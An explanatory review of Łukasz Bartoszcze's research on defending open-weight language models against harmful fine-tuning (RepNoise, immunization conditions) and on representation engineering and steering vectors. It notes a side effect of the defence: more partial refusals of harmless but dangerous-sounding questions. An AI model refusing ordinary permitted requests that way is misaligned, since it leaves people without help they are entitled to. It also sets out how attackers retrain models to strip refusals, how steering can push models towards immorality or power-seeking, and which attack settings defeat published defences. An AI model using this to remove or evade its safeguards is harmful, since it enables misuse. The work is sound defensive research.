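# Łukasz Bartoszcze: career, research and views on representation engineering

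## Career record, collaborators and AI Safety Camp

Łukasz Bartoszcze is a machine learning researcher who has published from the University of Warwick in England and founded Wisent, a representation engineering company. His published research is small and recent. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, sets out what a defence must achieve to stop people from retraining a safe language model for harm. Most of the same group then built and tested such a defence, called RepNoise, in *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). Bartoszcze later led a literature survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025).

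The first two papers address a problem that arises because many developers let anyone download their models. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to remove the refusals. The survey addresses a related problem, which is that developers can test what a model writes but can see little of the internal computation that produced the text, and have few reliable ways to correct it.

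A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while people use it. Its *activations* are the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, so they differ between inputs. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model so that it helps people cause harm.

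A *representation* is the pattern of activations by which a model encodes a concept, such as honesty. Representation engineering means finding such patterns and using them to monitor or change the model's behaviour. As *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* explains, the researcher changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the prompt and weights alone. Researchers first collect contrastive pairs, each made of two texts that differ in one concept, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. They record the activations for many pairs and look for the direction in which the two sides consistently differ. In the simplest version, they then push the model in that direction by adding a list of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its activations. If h is the activations at some point in the model, v is the steering vector and α is the strength of the push,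 the model continues its computation from h + αv instead of h.

The same vector moves the output towards honesty when α is positive and away from it when α is negative. Concern that one vector could do both motivated the AI Safety Camp project that produced Bartoszcze's first papers.

### Publications and affiliations

| Date | Work | Bartoszcze's place among the authors | Affiliation | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
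| February 2024 | Rosati and colleagues, immunization paper, first version | Fourth of seven | Warwick | Preprint |
| November 2024 | Rosati and colleagues, immunization paper, final version | Fourth of six | Warwick | Findings of EMNLP 2024, pages 5234–5247 |
| December 2024 | Rosati and colleagues, RepNoise paper | Fourth of ten | Warwick | NeurIPS 2024 |
| February 2025 | Bartoszcze and colleagues, survey | First of nine | Wisent AI and Warwick | Preprint |

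EMNLP is a leading conference on natural language processing, and its Findings volume carries accepted papers that fall outside the main programme. The group presented RepNoise as a poster on 12 December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The conference's page for the poster (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, *Representation Noising*) lists nine authors and omits David Atanasov, but the proceedings record and the paper both list all ten. Jan Batzner of the Weizenbaum Institute appears as an author on the first preprint of the immunization paper but not on the published version.

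Author order helps in judging Bartoszcze's part in these papers. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher. The order doesn't show what a fourth author contributed. Domenic Rosati is first author on both 2024 papers, so their central ideas are best credited to Rosati and the group. The survey is the only academic work listed with Bartoszcze as first author.

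The bibliographic index csauthors lists five records from 2024 and 2025 on its page *Lukasz Bartoszcze*. These cover the same three works, because the index lists the preprint and the conference version of each 2024 paper separately. It also keeps the RepNoise preprint's earlier, bolder title, "Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs". The conference version describes the method only as "a defence mechanism".

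Bartoszcze's degree, department, supervisor and current status at Warwick are unconfirmed. His papers' affiliation lines name the university but not his post or course of study. The csauthors page lists no thesis, but this is weak evidence because such indexes are often incomplete. Carsten Maple, also of Warwick, is an obvious candidate for supervisor because he co-wrote the RepNoise paper and is last author of the survey, but he could equally be a colleague or a senior academic who advised on particular papers.

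Bartoszcze first lists Wisent as his affiliation on the survey, which gives the company's location as San Francisco. Co-author Kosi Asuzu also lists Wisent. The other co-authors were from Amazon Web Services, Perplexity, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Cambridge, the Canadian institute Mila and the University of Technology Sydney. Only Bartoszcze and Maple were also on the RepNoise team.

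### AI Safety Camp and asymmetric control

AI Safety Camp is an online programme in which volunteers work in small teams on research projects for about three months. The organisers' announcement, *AI Safety Camp 2024*, invited applications by 1 December for a camp that would run from January to April. Some roles required no background in AI safety. On the funding site Manifund, the organisers describe the camp as "part incubator and part talent funnel", meaning that it brings newcomers into the field and helps experienced researchers form collaborations that outlast a single edition.

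The camp's ninth edition, in 2024, had 159 participants and two staff, according to the organisers' report *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. With so few staff, the camp relies heavily on its research leads, who each propose a project, revise it using the organisers' feedback, interview applicants and pick the team.

Rosati led project 25. The proposal, *Asymmetric control in LLMs*, starts from the observation that techniques for steering a model towards good behaviour seem to work just as well in reverse, which Rosati calls *symmetric control*. For example, CounterFact, the main benchmark for model editing (changing particular facts that a model has stored), scores a technique by how well it makes the model assert something false. The paper that gave representation engineering its name showed that steering could make models less moral or more inclined to seek power, as well as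 the opposite. Every improvement in safety researchers' methods therefore also helps people who want a harmful model.

The project looked for *asymmetric control*, meaning techniques that would work only towards alignment with human values and fail in the other direction. Rosati planned the work in three stages:

1. Define symmetric and asymmetric control precisely enough to test them, and build a benchmark. The benchmark would separate changes that people should be able to make, such as correcting a fact, from changes that a model should resist, such as injecting misinformation.
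2. Measure how symmetric the existing steering and editing techniques are.
3. Try to build an asymmetric technique, a stage that Rosati called the "moonshot".

Most of the effort was to go into the definition and its evaluation. A publishable result needed a definition, a test procedure and measurements of current methods, while a new technique was a bonus. For the third stage, Rosati listed some easy starting points, including careful prompting and training a model on examples of acceptable and unacceptable steering. Rosati expected these to work poorly because they would not carry over to new settings or really protect the model. A more ambitious idea was to alter a model's weights in advance to "inoculate" it against harmful changes. Developers might then certify a model as inoculated before releasing it.

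The proposal was for a team of three to five people, with room for more if enough applied to cover concepts, evaluation, experiments and new techniques separately. Rosati planned to spend 20 hours a week on it and hoped that someone else would coordinate the team.

Rosati was open about the chance of failure. The proposal reads, "Not convinced? Neither are we", and leaves open the possibility that asymmetric control is unachievable. A negative result would still be useful, because it would give researchers a reason to be more careful about developing and publishing control techniques.

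There is a serious argument that the project could not fully succeed. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly capable system could pursue almost any aim. If something similar holds for methods of control, a technique that makes a model serve one set of values should need little change to make it serve another, and the project could achieve a mild asymmetry at most. Factual accuracy may be an exception. True statements are consistent with one another, so pushing a model towards falsehood could create contradictions and damage its general ability, while pushing it towards truth would not. That reasoning does not extend easily to morality or the pursuit of power, because a harmful model can be coherent.

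Success would also have carried risks, since a model that resists control sounds dangerous even if it resists only bad changes. Rosati answered that the project sought methods that could not block changes towards alignment, and that resistance in a text-generating model is very different from resistance in an agent that acts in the world. The second point is weaker now that developers build agents out of language models. Rosati also warned that asymmetry might hold in tests but break down on unfamiliar inputs, so the proposal calls for theoretical guarantees as well as experiments.

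### From steering to fine-tuning

The team changed direction quickly. The camp began in mid-January 2024, and the first preprint on harmful fine-tuning was out by February. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, a post by Rosati, Wehner and Atanasov on the forum LessWrong dated 6 June 2024, explains how the new topic relates to the original project. Common alignment techniques can make a model more toxic as easily as less toxic, so the three wanted models that stay adaptable for harmless purposes but resist harmful ones. They equate this aim with the asymmetric control that their camp project had set out to explore.

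The original project's goal was a technique that works in only one direction, whereas the papers' goal is a model that accepts harmless training and resists harmful training. The newer goal is close to the proposal's idea of inoculation, and the later word "immunization" keeps the medical comparison. The threat also changed, from steering and editing to fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues exclude attacks by model editing from their framework, and Rosati, Wehner and Atanasov exclude attacks by steering too. According to the post, a model immune to harmful fine-tuning would still be unsafe if an attacker could undo its refusals by changing its activations. The narrower problem was easier to define and test, but the immunization paper does not answer the project's first question, which was whether anyone can build a steering method that works only towards good ends.

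These papers link Bartoszcze to the camp. The proposal names only Rosati, because the team did not yet exist, and Bartoszcze is not an author of the LessWrong post. But according to the post, the immunization work "was done as part of AI Safety Camp", and Bartoszcze co-wrote the paper it summarises. Rosati has also publicly thanked everyone who co-wrote the two 2024 papers for their hard work and for making the camp enjoyable. Together this is good evidence that Bartoszcze took part in project 25, but it doesn't show which part of the work Bartoszcze did.

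### The collaborators

Rosati had worked on natural language processing since 2016, mostly with scientific texts, and on the safety of text generation at the company scite.ai since 2020. By the time of the proposal, Rosati had begun a doctorate at Dalhousie University in Canada, studying model editing and steering as safety measures. Rosati was working there with Hassan Sajjad and Frank Rudzicz, the last two authors on both 2024 papers. The project therefore combined a camp team with an existing doctoral programme, which helps explain how three months of volunteer work led to two conference papers.

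RepNoise has all six authors from the published immunization paper: Bartoszcze, Rosati, the two supervisors, Jan Wehner and Kai Williams of Swarthmore College. Its four new authors are Atanasov from the University of Toronto, Robie Gonzales from Dalhousie, Subhabrata Majumdar from the company Vijil, and Maple.

Wehner's later work is the closest to Bartoszcze's. Wehner was at TU Delft for the immunization paper and had moved to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany by the time of RepNoise. On its page *Jan Wehner*, the European research network ELLIS describes Wehner's doctoral project there as research on representation engineering for the safety and interpretability of language models. ELLIS writes that the technique "lacks a strong taxonomy and critical evaluation". Wehner planned to write a survey first, then examine the technique's weaknesses, and finally improve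 the methods.

Wehner and four co-authors published that survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, 2025), on 27 February 2025. Bartoszcze, who was not a co-author, published a separate survey of representation engineering with a different team the same month. Both had been members of the group that wrote about harmful fine-tuning a year earlier.

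## Defending models against harmful fine-tuning

In the immunization paper, Rosati and colleagues argue that a model is unsafe if further training can easily remove its safeguards, even if it behaves well on release. They define the attack and set out what a defence must achieve. The team then expanded and built RepNoise to meet those requirements.

### The attacker's budget

The attacker has the weights of a safety-trained model, which the developer released or someone stole. The attacker fine-tunes the model on prompts paired with harmful answers so that it gives similar answers. The defender can prepare the model before release but has no control over it afterwards.

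Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker has enough harmful examples but too little computing power to train a large language model from scratch. An attacker who could do that would not need the released model, and the team leaves that threat to compute governance, meaning controls on the hardware that large training runs require. Against other attackers, the defender tries to make the attack require more training steps than the attacker can run. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly.

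The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and not reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores given to its own outputs. It also lets the defender decide what counts as harm, and the team acknowledges that any such definition may protect some groups at the expense of others.

Rosati treats harmful fine-tuning as one case of a wider problem, *training-time domain authorization*. The aim is to make it impossible, difficult or expensive to train a model towards chosen behaviours, such as fraud or weapons development. This programme focuses on what a model can still learn, whereas most safety work focuses on how a finished model behaves in use. Rosati hopes eventually to prove how much effort an attack requires, so that an outside body could certify a model before release. That would put the "inoculation" idea from project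 25 into practice.

### Four conditions for an immunized model

The first condition is *resistance*. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness, such as a classifier's score for the model's answers, and sets the highest acceptable score, φ. Let f(t) be the score after t steps of harmful training. A model has strong resistance if f(t) ≤ φ however long the attack continues. It has weak resistance if f(t) exceeds φ only after more steps than the attacker can run.

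Suppose, for example, that the threshold φ is 0.3, and that an undefended model crosses it at step 100 and a defended one at step 1,000. The defended model has weak resistance against an attacker who can pay for 500 steps, but not against one who can pay for 2,000. It does not have strong resistance, because it eventually crosses the threshold. If each step costs ten cents, the defence raises the price of a harmful model from $10 to $100, so an attack can still be cheap after a tenfold improvement.

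For a strict test, Rosati and colleagues suggest setting the threshold φ to the original model's score before any attack. They also describe a lenient test, which requires only that an attack leave the defended model less harmful than it would leave an undefended one. They consider the lenient test useful as an early research goal but do not count passing it as a real defence.

The other conditions concern the defence's reach and its side effects:

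- *Stability* means that the defended model performs about as well as the original on harmless tasks.
- *Generalization* means that the defence works against harmful examples the defender never had. These may come from the same domain as the defender's examples or, in a harder test, from a different one.
- *Trainability* means that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in roughly the usual number of steps.

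Trainability is optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. But the team expects that such a model would give ordinary users a reason to break the defence.

### How RepNoise works

RepNoise is a round of extra training before release. It uses pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one harmful and one a refusal or other safe reply. Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures its errors. RepNoise reduces a combination of three:

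L = L_harmless + α·L_noise − β·L_harmful

L_harmless measures the model's errors on harmless text, so reducing it preserves ordinary ability. L_harmful measures errors in predicting harmful answers. The minus sign means training increases those errors, which weakens the model's ability to produce such answers. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so reducing it makes them more like noise. The constants α and β set the strength of the last two terms.

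RepNoise includes the noise term because a model can stop producing harmful text while still encoding most of the information needed to produce it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and training that only penalises harmful answers changes the last few layers most. An attacker can then recover the behaviour quickly from the earlier layers. To prevent this, RepNoise applies the noise and harmful-text terms at every layer.

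The reasoning comes from information theory. The *mutual information* I(X;Z) measures how much the activations Z reveal about the harmful input X. Because the output Y depends on the input only through the activations, I(X;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z). If the activations look like the same noise whatever the input, they carry no information from which to build a harmful answer. Rosati and colleagues also argue that reducing this information makes a training run less likely to reach a harmful model. Their derivation uses a simplified approximation of how training proceeds, and it gives no minimum number of steps for an attack.

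The team tested RepNoise with parts of the method switched off, and the results support its design. Without the noise term, RepNoise still stopped a small attack but failed against a large one. Without the term that weakens harmful predictions, it failed against both. The team also froze some layers of a 32-layer model so that RepNoise could not change them. Freezing the first ten layers removed the protection entirely, while freezing the last dozen made almost no difference.

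The evidence that RepNoise removes information is weaker. The team trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from a model's activations whether a text was harmful. An early version of RepNoise made the probe clearly less accurate. The version used for the main results resisted attacks better but lowered the probe's average accuracy by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. A probe for recognising harmful text may miss changes in the information needed to write it. Still, the result makes the team's explanation of why RepNoise works less certain.

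### Results against attacks

The main experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, a safety-trained Meta model with about seven billion weights. The team ran similar tests on a larger Llama model and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. The attacks used either 1,000 or 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers covering 14 types of harm. The team also varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. A classifier then gave the model's answers to new harmful questions a score from 0 to 1.

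The table gives average scores for the weakest and strongest of the six attacks in the main comparison. Lower scores are better.

| Defence | Before attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Additional safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial loss | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
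| Security Vectors | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Gradient ascent uses only the term that worsens harmful predictions, and adversarial loss adds the term that protects ability on harmless tasks. Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing while its activations are disturbed. Security Vectors requires the defender to control the attacker's training, which is impossible once the weights are public. Only RepNoise gave substantial protection against all six attacks. In a separate test, the team trained models on 351 examples of toxic writing. The undefended model's toxicity score rose from 0.24 to between 0.40 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's fell from 0.17 to 0.07 or less.

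These effects are large and do not depend on the team's own classifier. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5, the attacked RepNoise model averaged 1.8 and the attacked undefended model 4.3. But after the BeaverTails attacks, RepNoise does not meet the immunization paper's strict threshold. The defended model scored between 0.08 and 0.13, compared with 0.05 for the original model.

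The main tests were also a best case for the defence, because the team trained it on the same examples the attacker used. Separate tests suggest that this overlap mattered little within BeaverTails. The team withheld five types of harm from the defence's training, including violence and privacy violations, and then attacked with each. Scores stayed at or below 0.14, compared with 0.40 to 0.81 without a defence.

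RepNoise had little effect on the model's general ability, with scores on seven standard benchmarks staying within 0.02 of the original's. The defended model also matched the original in learning five harmless tasks that involved turning text into structured data. However, its rate of full compliance with questions that merely sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb, fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

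### Failures that the team reported

Rosati and colleagues found that a higher learning rate or a second pass through the attack data could defeat RepNoise. Results also depended heavily on the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The defence survived three passes with one seed but failed after one pass with another. The team used a single seed for its main table and gave this sensitivity as its reason for not averaging over several. A developer using the method would need to test each defended model separately.

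The defence also failed when the attack data came from a different dataset than the defence data. RepNoise trained on BeaverTails did not prevent fine-tuning on toxic writing, and after the weakest such attack the defended model was more toxic than an undefended one. It also failed against 100 harmful questions from HEX-PHI, another question-answering dataset, with a score of 0.74. Adding other HEX-PHI examples to the defence data lowered the score to 0.01. RepNoise therefore meets the generalization condition only when the defender has anticipated the kind of data the attacker uses.

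The paper describes RepNoise as a defence against two further attacks, which overstates its results. The first attack, which trains a model to be absolutely obedient, raised the original model's harmfulness from 1.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale and the RepNoise model's from 1.0 to 3.4. The second is ordinary instruction training with no harmful content, which can weaken refusals by accident. It left the RepNoise model more harmful than the original, at 2.1 compared with 1.7.

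### The attack-budget objection

When Rosati presented the research programme online, a commenter asked how large an attack the defences were meant to withstand. One pass through 10,000 examples is tiny compared with the training that produced the model. The commenter suggested open-source developers determined to unlock a model might spend $1 million or more. A state or a large terrorist group might spend 1% to 10% of what it costs to train a model from scratch, and the commenter saw no promising way to stop attackers with that much money.

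Rosati agreed that this was a critical point and called the tested attacks "baby" sized. Rosati also conceded that such defences would not stop groups that could train their own models. The defences could still be worth having against everyone with less money. Rosati added that if governments could detect attempts to train a powerful model from scratch, a defence that made fine-tuning almost as expensive would become very valuable.

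The concession does not fully answer the objection, because groups that can train from scratch were already outside the threat model. The harder case is an attacker with a tenth of that budget, whom the immunization framework is supposed to cover. RepNoise's largest main test ran for about 1,250 training steps, which provides almost no evidence about such an attacker. Rosati acknowledged that the relationship between a defence's strength and the effort needed to break it still had to be worked out.

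### Later tests and newer defences

RepNoise is now a standard baseline for newer methods, including those in *Gradient Immunity* (2026) and *Token Buncher* (2025), but tests by other groups give no reason to rely on it to protect a released model. *Token Buncher* addresses harmful reinforcement learning, which the immunization paper had left for future work. *GIFT* (2025) adapts the noise technique to image-generation models.

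Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the first major challenge in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They re-examined RepNoise and TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated attacks, and warned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. According to the summary by Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) in *A Few Steps Further*, changing the random seed, the training software or the data was enough to overturn conclusions from the original tests. This fits the sensitivity that the RepNoise team had reported.

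Longer attacks also defeat RepNoise. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) attacked a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B. Between 13% and 16% of its answers were harmful for up to 20 passes through the attack data, rising to 43% at 50 passes and 56% at 100. Their attack trained a small set of added weights, so its pass counts are not comparable with those in the original tests.

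Their own defence, BECON, is meant to make the harmful loss almost flat around the released weights, so that each attack step achieves little. It did much better than RepNoise against short attacks, with 1% harmful answers after five passes. RepNoise did better at 20 and 50 passes, and by 100 the two were about three percentage points apart. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful training but does not prevent it.

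Rosati's later work is just as cautious. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether defended models could relearn hazardous biology. The team includes four of the RepNoise authors but not Bartoszcze. At four of the five learning rates tested, 30 to 40 fine-tuning steps raised the RepNoise model's accuracy from 33% to more than 60%. TAR also failed, after roughly 65 to 125 steps.

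The same paper shows theoretically that, for a broad class of defences that slow training, including a new one by the same team, an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by making the model larger. The overhead grows only in proportion to the model's size. The team still considers these defences useful for preventing accidental misuse, but argues that stopping a determined attacker will require a different kind of method.

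TAR had looked more promising when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) as the first method to withstand their own rigorous tests. Defences across the field have done poorly in broader tests. Zloczower and colleagues applied six other defences to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than when it was released, although one defence kept harmfulness low on one model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found at least one highly effective attack against each of 21 downloadable models, five of which had added defences. They also cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred.

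One reason is that a defender has to guess how the attacker will train. In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four other methods, mostly on image models, and found that protection weakened substantially when the attacker's data or settings differed from those the defender had simulated.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters dangerous material out of the data before a model's initial training. RepNoise has to remove knowledge the model already has, whereas a filtered model should never acquire it. An attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge as well as undo the refusals. Filtering suits specialised subjects such as biological weapons better than everyday harms such as abusive language, which a model can piece together from ordinary text.

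## The 2025 survey of representation engineering

Bartoszcze's next paper after RepNoise surveys representation engineering, which changes a model through its activations. Bartoszcze and colleagues sort and rate the published methods, and compare representation engineering with prompting and fine-tuning. They thank AI Safety Camp and the Feuer Scholarship at Warwick for support, but do not name the scholarship's holder.

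### Reading and control

The survey divides the field into two steps, finding a representation (*representation reading*) and changing it (*representation control*). Reading can be useful without control. For example, researchers have trained simple classifiers on activations to predict when a model is about to state something false.

Bartoszcze and colleagues distinguish three things that a representation can stand for:

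- A *concept* is a static property, such as truthfulness or morality.
- A *task* is a particular user request that the model would complete better if some helpful representation were stronger.
- A *function* is something the model does, such as writing correct Python code, answering in Spanish or seeking power.

The boundaries are loose. The survey's abstract lists power-seeking as a concept, and its main table sorts methods by four goals instead: personalisation, security, performance and truthfulness. The distinction is still useful because a method that works for one kind of representation may fail for another.

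### How to build a steering vector

The standard method starts from contrastive pairs of texts, such as an honest and a dishonest answer. Researchers run both texts of each pair through the model, record the activations at the same layer and subtract the dishonest text's activations from the honest text's. The steering vector v is the average of these differences over N pairs, v = (1/N) Σ (Rᵢ⁺ − Rᵢ⁻), where Rᵢ⁺ and Rᵢ⁻ are, in this example, the activations for the honest and dishonest texts in pair i. Researchers then add v, multiplied by a number α, to the activations R of a new text, which gives R' = R + αv.

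Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the first pair gives (3, 2) for the honest text and (2, 0) for the dishonest one, a difference of (1, 2). The second pair gives (2, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 0). The average difference is v = (1, 1). If a new text produces R = (2, 0) and α is 0.5, then R' = (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (2.5, 0.5). Setting α to −0.5 moves R in the opposite direction, to (1.5, −0.5).

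The example also shows that an average difference may not match any of the pairs. Both pairs differ by 1 in the first number, but in the second number one pair differs by 2 and the other by 0, which average to 1. Wehner and colleagues cite evidence that steering works poorly for concepts whose differences vary like this from pair to pair.

Researchers call the averaging method Contrastive Activation Addition. Other methods use a single pair, take the direction in which the differences vary most, or train a classifier to separate the two sides and use its weights as the vector. Researchers can also remove a concept instead of adding to it, with R' = R − (R·v / |v|²)v. In the example, this gives (1, −1), which has no component in the direction of v.

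### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector makes sense only if the model encodes a concept roughly as a direction, so that moving further along it strengthens the concept. This assumption is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Early evidence came from word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In language models, linear classifiers can recover grammar and named entities from activations, and researchers have raised models' scores on truthfulness tests by shifting activations along a "truth" direction.

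The strong form of the hypothesis holds that models encode all features linearly, and the weak form holds that they encode some features linearly. Bartoszcze and colleagues find much more support for the weak form. This is partly because evidence for the strong form also supports the weak one, while a single counterexample refutes only the strong one.

Their main counterexample is weak, however. They cite research in which a model seemed to encode the state of a board game non-linearly, but Wehner and colleagues cite later work that found the colours on an Othello board in linear form. Researchers who fail to find a direction may only have looked for the wrong one. Wehner and colleagues give a better counterexample. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and no straight direction can represent "later in the week" if Sunday leads back to Monday.

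An engineer cannot tell from the weak form which concepts a vector can steer. Bartoszcze and colleagues accept that a single general method may be impossible. Another difficulty is *superposition*, the idea that a model encodes more features than its activations have dimensions. In the two-number example, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third concept must overlap with at least one of the others, and steering one concept also shifts any concept that overlaps with it.

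Even a vector that works may not be the only representation of a concept. Wehner and colleagues cite research that found 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each made a model write code.

### What the ranking can show

The survey's central table has 40 entries in six groups: fixed vectors, vectors whose strength adapts to the input, methods that use several models, alternatives to fine-tuning, methods based on sparse autoencoders, and other methods. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The table lists where each method intervenes, what it is for and how well it performs.

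Bartoszcze and colleagues rated each method's performance by whether later research has shown it to be less effective, whether it makes the model's writing less fluent, and how widely its inventors tested it. They based the ratings on published work and did not test the methods in a common experiment.

The ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to which methods have published support and which have known problems. They can't show that a higher-rated method would beat a lower-rated one on the same model and task, because the inventors used different models, data and measures. New methods also have an advantage on the first question, since other researchers have had little time to find their faults. Some entries also do different jobs, as LEGEND labels training data while Contrastive Activation Addition steers a model's answers.

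Bartoszcze and colleagues report that studies found Contrastive Activation Addition the most reliable of the simple methods, but they also describe tests in which it worked on multiple-choice questions and failed when the model wrote freely. In one of these tests, researchers tried to make a model short-sighted, but it gave nearly equal probability to short-sighted and far-sighted answers.

### Risks

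The survey's best-supported warning is that steering damages the model's other abilities. Interventions that made some models safer also lowered their scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, by as much as 15–20%. Beyond a certain point, helpfulness falls with the square of the steering strength, and very large vectors reduce a model to near-random guessing. In later experiments on 50 behaviours, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) similarly found that a trait grows stronger as the steering strength α rises, then peaks and fades.

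Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect, as it did on nearly half the examples in some datasets. A vector may also capture an incidental feature of its training pairs. If the truthful examples are all short and simple, the vector may make the model write simple sentences instead of true ones.

Combined vectors interfere with each other's effects, so a developer who wants a model to be both more truthful and harder to trick cannot rely on adding two vectors to get both. Adding the vectors at different layers seems to work better than merging them into one.

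Most of the added computation goes into finding a good setup. Adding a vector to a running model takes little computing, but someone first has to choose the examples, the layer, the position in the text and the strength. Published methods have used from one pair to 10,000 examples, and strengths from 0.25 to 4. Testing 32 layers, five strengths and three positions would mean 480 combinations for one concept in one model.

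*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested three models, keeping the steering step fixed and changing only the activations used to build the vector. This substantially changed how often steering worked. Activations from just before the model produced the behaviour worked best, while those from text that merely contained the behaviour were less reliable.

### The research agenda

Bartoszcze and colleagues want standard tests that use free writing as well as multiple choice, measure the probabilities behind an answer, compare different behaviours on one scale and include simple baselines. They also want a theory that predicts the best layer and strength for steering, so that engineers don't have to search for them. Most experiments they reviewed used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and they call for tests on larger ones. They also want steering that adapts to each input, a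 subject of Bartoszcze's own research proposals.

Images and video bring new problems. For example, a vector meant to make a cooking video happier might instead make some ingredients more prominent, because different kinds of data do not share one set of directions.

The agenda also includes the problem that started the AI Safety Camp project. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that "any beneficial intervention can be easily reversed" and call for ways to build good representations into a model permanently. They still treat this as an open problem a year after the camp, and after RepNoise.

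### The Wehner survey

Bartoszcze and colleagues call their February 2025 survey the first study to review work on representation engineering, and Wehner and colleagues call theirs the first comprehensive survey of it. Both appeared in the same month, so neither claim means much, and it is more useful to compare how the two teams organise the field.

Wehner and colleagues, who reviewed more than 130 papers, add a stage between finding a representation and changing it. In this stage, which they call *operationalization*, researchers choose a mathematical object to stand for the concept. This is usually a vector, but it can be a matrix that describes a whole region of activations. The extra stage makes explicit the two-step scheme's assumption that the concept is a direction. It also provides a place for matrix methods such as conceptors, which Bartoszcze and colleagues put under "other approaches".

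The Bartoszcze survey has a wider scope than the survey by Wehner and colleagues. It treats reading representations as half of the field and covers many studies that only detect what a model represents. Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering as changing representations to control behaviour, so they treat detection mainly as preparation. The Bartoszcze survey therefore covers more of the work on monitoring a model without altering it.

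The teams agree on most of the weaknesses, including lost ability, interference, sensitivity to settings and the lack of theory. They also agree that averaging differences is the best simple way to find a vector. It performed best in six of the seven papers that Wehner and colleagues found on the question. The teams disagree about combining steering with other methods. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that adding it to fine-tuning has unpredictable effects, while Wehner and colleagues found four papers that combined steering with prompting, fine-tuning or other methods, and all four reported better control.

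Both teams favour representation engineering over other methods, but Wehner and colleagues show their evidence. They counted the papers in which each approach gave better control. Representation engineering did better than prompting in 18 papers and worse in 7. It did better than fine-tuning in 18, equally well in 3 and worse in 5. They caution that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a new representation engineering method, whose inventors have an interest in its success. Only 35% of the papers they reviewed reported how steering affected the model's general abilities.

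### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Bartoszcze and colleagues write that steering is more powerful than prompting and can take a model beyond what fine-tuning can achieve. Results from a benchmark released the month before their survey suggest the opposite, at least for prompting.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two of Google's Gemma-2 models. It covers 500 concepts, mostly narrow topics. Each answer gets three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or zero if any score is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one steered so hard that it becomes unreadable gets zero, however strongly it expresses the concept.

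| Method | Mean steering score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Averaged-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.165 |

The averaged-difference vector described above scored about a quarter as much as prompting at control, but it was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contains a concept. This supports the survey's decision to separate reading from control.

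The comparison with fine-tuning depends on what counts as representation engineering. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of added weights. LoReFT instead trains an edit to the activations, and it outperformed LoRA. Both surveys count LoReFT as representation engineering, so the result supports their claim that the approach can compete with fine-tuning. But LoReFT learns from examples much as fine-tuning does, so its success is weak evidence that simple steering vectors can compete too.

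Wehner and colleagues discuss AxBench and report that prompting performed best. Bartoszcze and colleagues do not mention AxBench, even though they include a method published in February 2025. The omission matters because AxBench was the kind of common test they called for in their research agenda.

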